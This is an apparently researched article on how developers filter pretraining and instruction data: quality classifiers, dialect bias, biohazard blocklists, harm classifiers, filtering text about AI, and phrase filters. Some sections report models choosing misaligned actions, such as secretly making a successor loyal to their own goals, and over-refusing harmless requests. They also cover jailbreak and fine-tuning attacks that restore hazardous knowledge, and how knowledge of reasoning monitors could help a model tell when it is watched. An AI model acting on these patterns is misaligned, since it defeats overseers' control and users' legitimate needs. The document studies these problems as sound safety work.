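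The researchers also collected texts that are much more certain to be in AAL: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics or tweets. This suggests that the filters don't penalise AAL grammar itself, or at least that they penalise slang and the layout of lyrics more. But the test included no transcripts, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English, so it can't measure a gap between the dialects.

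A comparison of finished datasets is consistent with the main test. The dialect model assigned about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents to AAL, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a drop of about 97%. Part of the drop must be intended, since a filter for teaching material will remove song lyrics and casual chat in any dialect. A better test would compare casual writing in AAL with casual writing in mainstream English on the same topics and measure how much of each passes a realistic threshold.

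Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Natural speech in AAL is rare on the web, and much of what exists is song lyrics or imitation. Of the C4 pages where the native speakers found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts. A less strict filter would therefore keep both real AAL and caricature. The researchers also suggest that the scarcity of AAL helps explain why language models have trouble understanding it. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested only filters and corpora, not trained models.

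### From cut-offs to repetition

Quality scores can also determine how many times a page appears in the training data. In Olmo 3, the best web pages appeared up to seven times. The Olmo team sorted each topic's pages into 20 tiers by score and used a curve to set the number of copies for each tier. The curve had to give the topic its planned share of the mix, fit the planned length of training, and never exceed seven copies, a limit the team had found by experiment. In one test, the team built a mix of 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Including several copies of the top 5% and filling the rest of the mix with single copies of other pages worked better than using the top quarter once.

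The company Reflection adopted a milder version for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) says that keeping only the top three of 20 quality tiers worked best in small trial runs, but keeping the top six worked better in the largest trials. The final run was much larger still, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45% of the English web tokens. It repeated the best pages about twice and the average page about 1.5 times.

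Repetition can shrink a group's share of the training text without deleting anything. Suppose that a dialect makes up 5% of a pool and that all texts are equally long. The top tier gets seven copies and everything else gets one. The classifier puts 20% of other texts in the top tier, but only 5% of the dialect's. On average, a text in the dialect then appears

0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.3 times

and any other text appears

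0.20 × 7 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.2 times.

The dialect's share of the training text is therefore

(0.05 × 1.3) / (0.05 × 1.3 + 0.95 × 2.2) ≈ 3.0%

which means it has lost two fifths of its share although every document is still there. An audit that counts deleted documents would report no loss at all. The size of the effect depends on how the developers use the score:

| Treatment of the pool | Dialect's share |
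|---|---|
| Every text once | 5.0% |
| Top tier twice, the rest once | 4.4% |
| Top tier seven times, the rest once | 3.0% |
| Top tier only | 1.3% |

Repetition is thus gentler than a strict cut-off at the same tier, because the lower-scoring texts stay in. Actual pipelines combine the two. The Olmo and Beam teams both drop their lowest tiers and repeat their highest, so a dialect with low scores has some of its texts removed, and the repeated texts then reduce the share of those that remain.

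Ranking pages within each topic, as the Olmo team does, prevents some of the damage. If the classifier gives low scores to everything about fashion, fashion pages are still ranked only against each other, and the topic keeps its planned share. This doesn't protect a dialect that the classifier scores low, because people write in it about fashion, politics and cars, and their pages would end up in the lower tiers of each topic.

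### The case for scoring

Developers accept these side effects because scoring improves benchmark accuracy. With most of the good sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose as they kept a smaller fraction of top-scoring text. The exception was a set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest selection was probably too specialised. A second round of scoring can improve on the first. The researchers used OpenOrca to pick the top 20% of a web corpus, then trained a second classifier with that selection as the good set and kept the top 1%. Under the same conditions and without repeating any data, a model trained on the 20% reached 50.1% accuracy and one trained on the 1% reached 53.8%.

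Godey and colleagues compared four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on the top 10% of text by Gaperon's classifier had the highest average scores across five tests, ahead of the models trained on unfiltered text and on a looser selection.

The Beam team's experiments are probably the most informative for large models, because the team repeated them at several sizes. It measured gains as compute efficiency, meaning how much more computing the baseline would need to reach the same result. Repeating the top nine tiers according to score was about 10% more efficient than repeating them equally. The team treated gains below 5% as noise, so this improvement is modest but real.

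Replacing the classifier made more difference. The team first tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, such as well-written texts on taboo subjects, that people had labeled good or bad. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached 0.52 and DCLM's reached 0.65, while the team's own, trained on several hundred thousand labels from a language model, reached 0.91. Part of its lead may come from the same people having designed the labels and the test. But when the team used each classifier to select training data with the same repetition schedule, its own was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's, measured by how well the models predicted general web text. So at least one of the most popular classifiers could be improved a good deal, even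 by the developers' own standards.

Researchers have not settled how strict quality filters should be. In the experiments described earlier, Mohri and colleagues found that larger models with enough training did best on unfiltered data. The Beam team's shift from three tiers to six fits that pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend and found none they could distinguish from noise, but their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

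Most of these gains are on tests that resemble the good texts, which makes them hard to interpret. Godey and colleagues chose a classifier for general writing quality over one for educational content, and their finished models trailed most rivals on benchmarks. But a language model that judged how well different models continued ordinary texts tended to rate their main Gaperon models above all the others in both French and English. The researchers acknowledge that other decisions, such as their training code, may have lowered the benchmark results. Still, the contrast suggests that a developer who tunes a quality classifier only on benchmarks is partly selecting text that teaches models how to take tests.

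Another experiment raises doubts about the top of the ranking. Nait Saada and colleagues proposed that a model trained on a cleaner dataset should predict a dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one. This held when they dirtied text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not for tiers based on the OpenOrca classifier's scores. Models trained on middling tiers predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle is more varied. The researchers therefore recommend using these classifiers to remove bad text at scale, not to select a small "golden" subset. This is compatible with the gains from repetition, since the Olmo and Beam teams mix their top tiers with plenty of other text, but it is a good reason to keep the number of copies low.

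### Rating instruction examples

Instruction datasets are small enough for a capable language model to rate every request and answer, so developers don't need a small classifier. They keep the examples that pass a cut-off. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, applied this method to two large open datasets, Tulu (940,000 examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million).

Maths makes up 36% of the Tulu dataset and coding 15%, and 95% of its examples are a single request with a single answer. SmolTalk has slightly less coding (13%) but far more editing, creative writing and advice, and 70% of its examples are longer conversations. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each full dataset. The model trained on SmolTalk had the higher average across 14 benchmarks (51.38 against 50.32), but the one trained on Tulu scored higher on HumanEval,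 a programming test (58.54 against 54.51).

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled each example with a task category and rated the request from "very poor" to "excellent". Answers in longer conversations got a score from 0 to 5, and single answers got one on a continuous scale. More than 80% of the requests in both datasets were good or excellent. About 10% were poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context.

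Among single exchanges, poor requests also tended to have low-scoring answers, so an answer's score partly measures the question. A strict cut-off on either rating will remove vague requests first, but people often send assistants vague requests, and a model has to learn to ask what they mean. In longer conversations, answers often scored well even after a poor first request, because a later turn cleared up the confusion. Magpie, the tool Djuhera and colleagues used, originally judged only the first exchange and would have missed these clarifications, so they had to adapt it to read whole conversations.

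To test selection by rating, the researchers drew representative samples of about 100,000 examples from each of the two datasets. They kept only examples whose requests were rated excellent. Answers in longer conversations also needed the full score of 5, and single answers had to score above the median. About 80,000 examples passed, or 40% of the total.

The Llama model trained on this selection was generally better than one trained on the Tulu sample, and it had the best results on reasoning and common sense. It scored 66.64% on GSM8K, compared with 65.88% for the model trained on the Tulu sample. But it was more than two points worse at following precise instructions and clearly worse at programming, and it did worse overall than the model trained on the SmolTalk sample. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved at following instructions but also tended to do worse at programming.

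The SmolTalk sample is a useful comparison because nobody had selected its examples by rating for this experiment. Training on the whole sample gave a better model overall than training on the best-rated 40% of both samples combined. However, the best-rated set was also smaller and mixed two sources, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting by rating. A cleaner test would compare that set with 80,000 examples drawn at random from the same 200,000.

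The loss in coding is what one would expect if ratings aren't comparable across tasks. Someone who pastes in a broken function and writes "fix this" has made a perfectly normal coding request, but a rater that looks for context and clear instructions may not call it excellent. Suppose that coding makes up 15% of a pool, and that 25% of the coding examples pass the cut-off compared with 40% of the others. Coding then falls to

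(0.15 × 0.25) / (0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.40) ≈ 9.9%

of the selected data. A single cut-off thus changes the mix of tasks even though nobody has decided to change it, much as a quality tier changes the share of a dialect.

The same could happen to safety data. The answer scores are meant to reflect helpfulness, and a rater may give a short, correct refusal a low score. If so, a cut-off would remove some of the examples that teach a model when to decline. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test for this, and none of their 14 benchmarks measures refusals.

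The final dataset, TuluTalk, addresses the uneven results by combining highly rated examples with a deliberate spread of tasks. It is 14% smaller than Tulu and 27% smaller than SmolTalk, but models trained on it match or beat those trained on either dataset on key benchmarks. The ratings therefore helped in choosing among coding examples or among pieces of advice, but not in deciding how much of each an assistant needs.

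## Removing harmful text and text about AI before pretraining

Developers also remove well-written text because of what a model could learn from it. A virology paper may pass every format and quality test and still contain details that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing such text matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a developer only trains such a model to withhold dangerous information, a user can usually undo that with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model resists such tampering better if it has never read the dangerous material.

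### A blocklist followed by a classifier

The researchers used the public benchmark WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for real weapons instructions. Its questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. The benchmark comes with 24,453 research papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

To make a blocklist, the researchers had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters extract technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then check whether each term on its own related to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers. A random sample of the final 6,178 terms includes "filoviruses" (the family that Ebola belongs to), but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that genetics laboratories use every day.

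A document with two or more of these terms goes on to a second stage. One sentence in the paper implies that the threshold is more than two, but the researchers give it as "two or more" four times, including in their description of the experiments. A single match therefore has no effect, whereas under C4's word list it deletes the page. Of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, 91.58% stayed below the threshold, as did 90.64% of those in the midtraining data.

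The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents labelled as hazardous or harmless. Most of the labelled papers were scientific articles, which differ greatly from typical web pages, so a Llama model rewrote some of them as lectures, exams and popular articles. The Llama model also labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught. ModernBERT reads a long document in pieces, and the software removes the document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%. O'Brien and colleagues accepted losing some harmless text in order to miss as little hazardous text as possible.

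The blocklist alone removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduces this to 0.94%. If the classifier is roughly right at this higher threshold, only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist caught was hazardous. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. However, more than a third of the test documents were hazardous and many of the others were biology papers, so these figures are a poor guide to how the blocklist performs on web text.

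Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the computation used to train one model. About half of that went into generating examples for the classifier, which a developer would have to do only once. Looking up terms doesn't require graphics processors, and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the documents. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

The researchers also looked at some of the midtraining documents that both stages had rejected. Many were biomedical, such as a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and an answer about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. Others had nothing to do with biology:

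- a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the organisers called off because of Covid-19
- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave
- a programmer's question about making compiled code harder to reverse-engineer

Covid probably explains the first two. O'Brien and colleagues prompted the Llama model to lean towards "hazardous" when labelling web pages with technical text about Covid, then trained ModernBERT on those labels. Their prompt for extracting terms excluded "coronavirus" as too common, but "coronaviruses" still ended up on the list. They acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of false positives, but they didn't measure it on the actual corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

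### Hazardous and general knowledge after filtering

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They first had to fix the WMDP-Bio benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% and three language models got 405 of the questions right from the answer options alone. They removed those 405 questions and also made a second version that hides the options and compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

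| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

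Every filtered model scored about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, and lost six to nine points but stayed well above chance when they were shown. The gap was probably a real difference in knowledge, rather than unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions because the filters had removed quizzes. Further training on nearly 99,000 such questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so practice with the format did not close the gap.

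Stricter filtering had little benefit. Using only the blocklist removed 9.36% of the midtraining documents, compared with 4.96% for both stages, yet the two resulting models differ by half a point in average hazardous knowledge. Most of the lenient two-stage version's lead on the general tests comes from LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA results seem noisy, since the unfiltered model scores 47% in one part of the paper and 52% in another. On the other three tests, all five models average between 58.3% and 59.2%.

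The filters' many mistakes therefore did little measurable damage to general ability. They may still have damaged medical knowledge, because the text the filters removed was largely biomedical. Worse answers about infections would hardly lower an average score across common sense, reading and dozens of school and professional subjects.

The loss of hazardous knowledge was hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted relearning the material far longer than those with only post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text. But a filtered model can still use a hazardous paper that someone pastes into the prompt, which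 circuit breaking largely prevents. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the paper.

### What a general harm classifier flags

Biological weapons are a fairly narrow subject with a technical vocabulary. Harmful text in general has no such vocabulary, so developers who want to remove all kinds of it often run a classifier over the whole corpus. One public example is the classifier that Maini and colleagues built in 2025 for SafeLM, a family of small models with safety measures in pretraining. The classifier scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe).

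In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran this classifier on text from the Olmo 3 corpus. It rated 77.4% of the documents safe and 1.0% severe. They treated a score of 3 or more as harmful, which flagged 4.7% of the documents. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

Of 975 documents with the top score, Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe, or about 26 documents. It rated 61% benign, with a score of 0 or 1. Typical mistakes were:

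- records of who owns a web address
- spam written for search engines
- lists of keywords about pirated media
- safety data sheets, which tell people how to handle chemicals
- source code

The classifier may have reacted to vocabulary. A safety data sheet has to mention poisoning, burns and explosions, and source code often contains commands such as "kill" and "execute". Severe text is also rare, which probably contributed.

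The figure of 2.7% makes the classifier look worse than it is, since a document with a score of 5 that deserved a 4 counts as a mistake even though it is harmful. For the question of what a filter should delete, it matters more how many flagged documents belonged below the threshold of 3. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents that the classifier had given a 3, which puts all of those below the threshold. They come from the largest flagged group, with 2.7% of the corpus. Adding the benign documents among those marked severe gives

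(2.7 × 0.85 + 1.0 × 0.61) / 4.7 ≈ 62%

so at least about three fifths of the flagged documents were not harmful by the researchers' own definition. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation counts every document with a score of 4 as harmful, and Claude lowered 98% of those scores. All this takes Claude's ratings as correct. Another annotator might be stricter, but hardly strict enough to make a safety data sheet severe.

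The classifier rarely underrated the harm in documents it flagged. Of 1,000 with a score of 3 or 4, Claude raised only three to severe. The audit didn't sample the 95% of documents with lower scores, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

Minder and colleagues could accept this precision because they used the scores mainly to select documents for comment. In their method, a language model writes a short first-person reflection on a document, based on a written set of principles, and the researchers insert it into the text. The reflections are meant to give the future assistant its values during pretraining. A safety data sheet that the classifier flags by mistake gets an unnecessary comment but stays in the corpus, whereas a developer who used the same scores to delete documents would remove it.

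### Identical post-training with and without the flagged text

The study included such a deletion for comparison. One model, Vanilla, learned from every document. Another, Filtered, was given the same documents in the same order but did not learn from those scoring 3 or more, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Both then went through identical post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which dealt with safety.

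The two models were similar. The researchers tested them on ConstitutionEval, a set of questions with four possible actions, only one of which fits the written principles. At 1.7 billion parameters, Filtered chose that action 30% of the time and Vanilla 26%. The confidence intervals overlapped, and random guessing would score 25%. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers inferred priorities from choices in moral dilemmas. Both models ranked learning and creativity highest and privacy and freedom lowest. The models also had similar general ability. In a discussion of the preliminary version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the researchers wrote that the filtered baseline was "not significantly safer" than the unfiltered one.

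Most of what the filter removed wasn't harmful, so this result doesn't show that removing harmful text has little effect. A precise filter might have given a different result. The comparison is more informative about the filter's mistakes. The models also refused harmless requests at about the same rate, so losing the data sheets and code along with the harmful text doesn't seem to have made the assistant noticeably more cautious, at least at this size and with this post-training.

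### SafeLM's refusals

Minder and colleagues found, however, that SafeLM itself refused 33.2% of requests in OR-Bench and XSTest, two sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive. Their own variants with 1.7 billion parameters refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. SafeLM's developers used the same classifier, so its false positives may seem to explain the extra refusals.

SafeLM differs from the other models in too many ways for that. Besides filtering, Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe pages as safer accounts, added examples of refusals and moral education to the pretraining data, and marked harmful text with a special token. Any of these could encourage refusals, most obviously the added examples of refusals. According to the preliminary version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, SafeLM was also pretrained on about ten times as many tokens as the other models, from a different corpus.

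Another test suggests that post-training was the main cause of SafeLM's extra refusals. Minder and colleagues took SafeLM's base model, which has all the pretraining measures but none of the instruction tuning, and gave it the same post-training as their own models. It then refused 17.3% of the harmless requests, barely more than the highest rate among their own models. If the pretraining data had been the main cause, most of the extra refusals should have remained. However, attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests succeeded more often after the new post-training than with the original SafeLM.

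The classifier may still affect refusals. The remaining gap between 17.3% and the lowest variant's 13.6% could come from SafeLM's pretraining, and a classifier's mistakes could also affect refusals indirectly, for instance if developers use it to choose which pages to rewrite. To isolate the classifier's effect, researchers would need to train a SafeLM without the filter but with everything else unchanged.

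### Filtering out text about AI

Other researchers have removed text about AI, even though it isn't harmful in the usual sense. Novels, news articles and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on enough of this text might learn that AIs behave this way, then do the same when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested for it by changing the text about AI in models' training data.

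The researchers filtered the data with a two-stage blocklist. The first stage searched for general discussion of AI, and the second for negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. No classifier rechecked the flagged documents. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others.

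A blocklist this broad must remove many harmless pages, but high recall suits an experiment meant to compare a model trained on the usual amount of text about AI with one trained on almost none. Every document about AI that the filter missed would weaken that comparison, while the researchers could replace a gardening page removed by mistake. The trade-off would be different for a commercial assistant, since users expect it to know something about AI.

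The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers want. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and measured how often each chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

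| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added texts about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added texts about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone reduced misaligned choices by about a third on the first set of questions and by nearly half on the second. This supports the hypothesis, but the filter also removed other text that matched and made the remaining text more repetitive. A control model with a random 9.3% of its documents replaced would show whether that affected the results.

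Adding text worked much better. The added documents, about 1% of the training data, described AI systems that face a difficult choice and do the right thing. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents to match each of the questions from articles, so the drop to 9% may partly reflect preparation for the test. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so the 6% is more convincing, although both sets cover similar dangers in the same format. Combining filtering with the added documents gave about the same result as the added documents alone.

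The differences became smaller after post-training but didn't disappear. With a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with added texts about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The filtered model also still chose it much more often than the model with the added texts. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, with an average score of 0.48 on seven benchmarks compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. Adding the texts about aligned AI lowered the average to 0.45 when done throughout pretraining and to 0.47 when done only near the end.

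Minder and colleagues also left the flagged text in the corpus and found a similar effect from their reflections. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained on reflections from the start scored 66.7% on ConstitutionEval, compared with 55.2% for Vanilla, although reflections made up only about 0.55% of the training tokens. It also chose risky actions in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than Vanilla.

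All of these models are small, and they were tested on picking an option rather than carrying out a task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues didn't examine whether the effects hold in the largest models, persist after the reasoning training that such models now get, or carry over to realistic work as agents.

### The case for keeping some harmful text

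A model that has never seen toxic text may have trouble recognising it, which may make it harder for post-training to suppress such text. Longpre and colleagues provided an early basis for this argument in 2023. Li and colleagues extended it in 2025, suggesting that bad data may lead to good models.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, both Li's team and SafeLM's developers found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien's team also attacked two SafeLM models, one with filtered pretraining data and one without. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to harmful further training but clearly more vulnerable to prompts that begin with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers warn against assuming that the same holds for large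 models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on extra texts about misaligned AI behaved worst on the questions from articles before post-training. After identical post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on texts about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They add that their texts about aligned AI often describe the wrong action too, because the AI in the story considers it before rejecting it. The filtered model was trained on few such stories and may have learned little about the considerations involved.

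In a more direct test of a related idea, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections on flagged documents but no longer let the model learn from the documents themselves. The improvement on ConstitutionEval largely vanished. Since most of the flagged documents were harmless, this may only show that reflections work better when the model also learns the text they refer to, not that it needs harmful text in particular.

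O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, which would reconcile the success of *Deep Ignorance* with the case for keeping harmful text. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can keep a model from acquiring it. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests take no special knowledge, and a model can pick them up from all sorts of text. Removing the worst examples may mainly leave the model without a clear idea of what to avoid.

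This distinction explains most of the results so far, but not all. Choosing a misaligned action is also a tendency, yet filtering out text about AI made it less common in the base model. Perhaps the expectation that AI systems misbehave is closer to a fact that models learn from a limited body of writing. Nobody has yet compared removing knowledge with removing toxic text in the same model, using equally precise filters. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out text on one subject, while the filter in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* removed many kinds of text and was often wrong.

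Tice and colleagues also think filtering is useful, especially for technical subjects. They cite *Deep Ignorance* and a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, as evidence that thorough filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of such subjects. They give the example of text on how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. For most other writing about AI, they suggest adding examples of good behaviour, putting descriptions of bad behaviour in context, and removing only especially harmful material.

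## Phrase filters on instruction data

Developers have other language models, known as teachers, write much of their instruction data. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, many of the maths and coding answers came from QwQ-32B and the chat answers from DeepSeek R1, both Chinese models. A new model trained on such answers also picks up habits its developers don't want. It may introduce itself by the teacher's name, refuse whatever the teacher refused, switch languages halfway through an argument or repeat the teacher's political views.

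These habits often come with recognisable wording, so developers search the answers for set phrases and delete the examples that contain them. Researchers use similar matching to detect refusals. Instruction datasets are much smaller than a web crawl, and some behaviours appear in only a few thousand examples, so filtering on a poorly chosen phrase can remove much of what a model would have learned about one of them.

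### The WizardLM dataset

WizardLM, the 2023 chatbot whose data Willison examined, was trained on 70,000 requests and answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the answers were refusals or contained moralising. Another developer wanted a version without this behaviour, so that people could add their own alignment afterwards. The resulting script removed 15,026 rows, or 21.5% of the data.

The script deleted any answer that contained a string from a long list. Willison looked at random samples of ten removed rows and quickly found harmless examples. One was a request to find the most frequent digit in a text that was missing.

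Several of the strings were short and ordinary. "I am an" matches "I am an AI language model" but also "I am an experienced accountant" in a cover letter. "Respectful" matches both a lecture on respectful language and advice on writing to a landlord. An apology can begin a refusal, a request for more information or a letter to a disappointed customer, and only the rest of the exchange shows which. A longer string such as "I cannot assist" produces fewer false matches but misses refusals worded differently.

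Adding strings to the list also adds false matches. Suppose that a list has 60 strings, that each occurs in 0.2% of harmless answers, and that they occur independently. The share of harmless answers that the list deletes is then

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁶⁰ ≈ 11%

even though every string looks quite safe when tested alone.

Willison didn't count the filter's mistakes, so its precision is unknown. Deleting the requests for missing text is still worrying, because they show a model what to do when it can't answer yet. A model that sees few of them may be more likely to invent a text and count its digits. This is a guess, since Willison compared the datasets and not the models trained on them.

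### Names of other models

Current filters are usually narrower. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) filtered all the datasets for its Tulu models for specific keywords, such as "OpenAI", and for empty messages, which reduced the final counts only slightly. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a similar filter on both requests and answers, for terms including "OpenAI", "Anthropic", "AI2" and "Allen Institute". The developers wanted to keep their model from imitating the style of other models or misidentifying its origin. Ai2's names are probably on the list because much of the Apertus data came from Ai2's datasets.

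Neither report lists the harmless texts that these words removed, but some are easy to predict. "OpenAI" would match a programmer's question about the company's software or a summary of a news story. "Allen Institute" would match the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and "AI2" would match a spreadsheet cell reference. "Anthropic" is also an adjective used in cosmology, and a filter that ignores capitals and word boundaries would match it inside "philanthropic". The same filters would miss an answer in which the model calls itself "a large language model trained by the makers of ChatGPT", unless "ChatGPT" is also on the list. They would also miss answers that copy the teacher model's style without naming it.

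There is still a good case for filtering out names aggressively. The data for Olmo 3's reasoning model contained only 290 examples about the model's own identity, out of about 2.25 million. If 0.1% of the answers had named another developer, they would have outnumbered those 290 examples by nearly eight to one. A deleted question about OpenAI's software is easy to replace with another programming question. Ettinger and colleagues write that keeping a model's identity straight takes "a meaningful amount of data work" when most of its data comes from other models.

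They also removed mentions of date cutoffs (when a model's training data ends), because a new model could repeat the teacher's date as its own. The rule could also remove a useful answer in which a model explains that it can't know about a recent election. If it searches only for the word "cutoff", it would also match a question about the cutoff date for school enrolment.

The Olmo team's filters removed at most about 1% of the data at each step, but this average hides large differences between subjects. After training the 7-billion-parameter model, and before training the one with 32 billion, the team filtered out answers that gave another model's identity and requests irrelevant to a text model, such as "generate a photo". The published counts for the two models show where the losses fell:

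| Part of the data | Examples for the 7B model | Examples for the 32B model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 83,054 | 76,209 | 8.2% |
| CoCoNot (requests a model shouldn't comply with) | 10,227 | 9,549 | 6.6% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 38,315 | 36,673 | 4.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 41,100 | 40,002 | 2.7% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 98,597 | 97,156 | 1.5% |
| Maths, science and code | 1,626,189 | 1,626,165 | under 0.01% |
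| All data | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 0.6% |

The three safety datasets together lost 3.8% of their examples, while maths, science and code lost 24 examples out of 1.6 million. The team intended part of this difference, since people talk to chatbots about chatbots, and a model may naturally mention who made it when refusing a request. But some of the losses may be mistakes. Lambert and colleagues included CoCoNot partly to teach models to handle requests outside their abilities, such as asking a text model for a photo. An example like this may be useless or harmful in ordinary chat data, especially if the answer pretends to attach a picture, but in CoCoNot it could teach the model to admit that it can't provide one. The counts don't separate the identity filter from the one for irrelevant requests, so it is unclear how many such examples the team lost.

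The Olmo team judged its filters with what it calls a "vibe test", an informal look at the model's answers to questions the team wrote. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing or reducing irrelevant topics in WildChat improved the model's behaviour, but they give no scores. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models can't serve as a before-and-after comparison either, because they differ in size as well as in data.

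A commercial model used to produce training data can also filter that data without the developer having planned it. For the reinforcement learning stage, the Olmo team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite requests from the Tülu 3 data to make them clearer. The vendor of such a model may block requests that its safety system flags. A blocked request comes back without a rewritten version or an answer, and the example drops out unless someone sends it to another model. The losses would probably be concentrated in medicine, crime, sex and security, where a vendor's filter is most likely to mistake a harmless question for a dangerous one. This is an inference from how such pipelines work, but it would mean that the vendor's threshold for blocking requests affects which examples the new model is trained on.

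### Chinese characters and repeated sentences

Ettinger and colleagues wanted Olmo 3 to reason in English, so they applied the limit of 5% Chinese characters to post-training answers as well as midtraining data. Software can check this limit by looking up each character's code. Unlike a phrase list, the rule allows an occasional match, so an essay that quotes one Chinese proverb will normally pass.

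Short answers are at greater risk. Ten two-character Chinese words total 20 characters, which is enough to delete any answer of up to 400 characters, so a small vocabulary list or an explanation of a restaurant menu could easily fail. Japanese text would usually fail too, because it uses many of the same characters, stored under the same codes.

Long answers can contain much more Chinese. A reasoning trace, the written working a model produces before its final answer, may run to 30,000 characters. It could include 1,499 Chinese characters, enough for several paragraphs, and still pass. The rule also doesn't detect a switch into French or Russian. Limiting the length of any unbroken Chinese passage would catch more of what the developers were worried about, but would also remove some legitimate translations.

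NVIDIA used a Qwen model to translate English examples into five languages for its Nemotron 3 Nano model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used the language identifier langdetect to discard samples that weren't mostly in the target language. It also discarded samples in which Qwen said it couldn't translate the text. This second rule is a reasonable use of phrase matching, because such a refusal usually doesn't belong in a translation. However, it could delete a correct translation of a conversation in which an assistant declines to translate something. Neither filter would catch cases where Qwen answered a question in the text instead of translating it, if the answer was in the target language.

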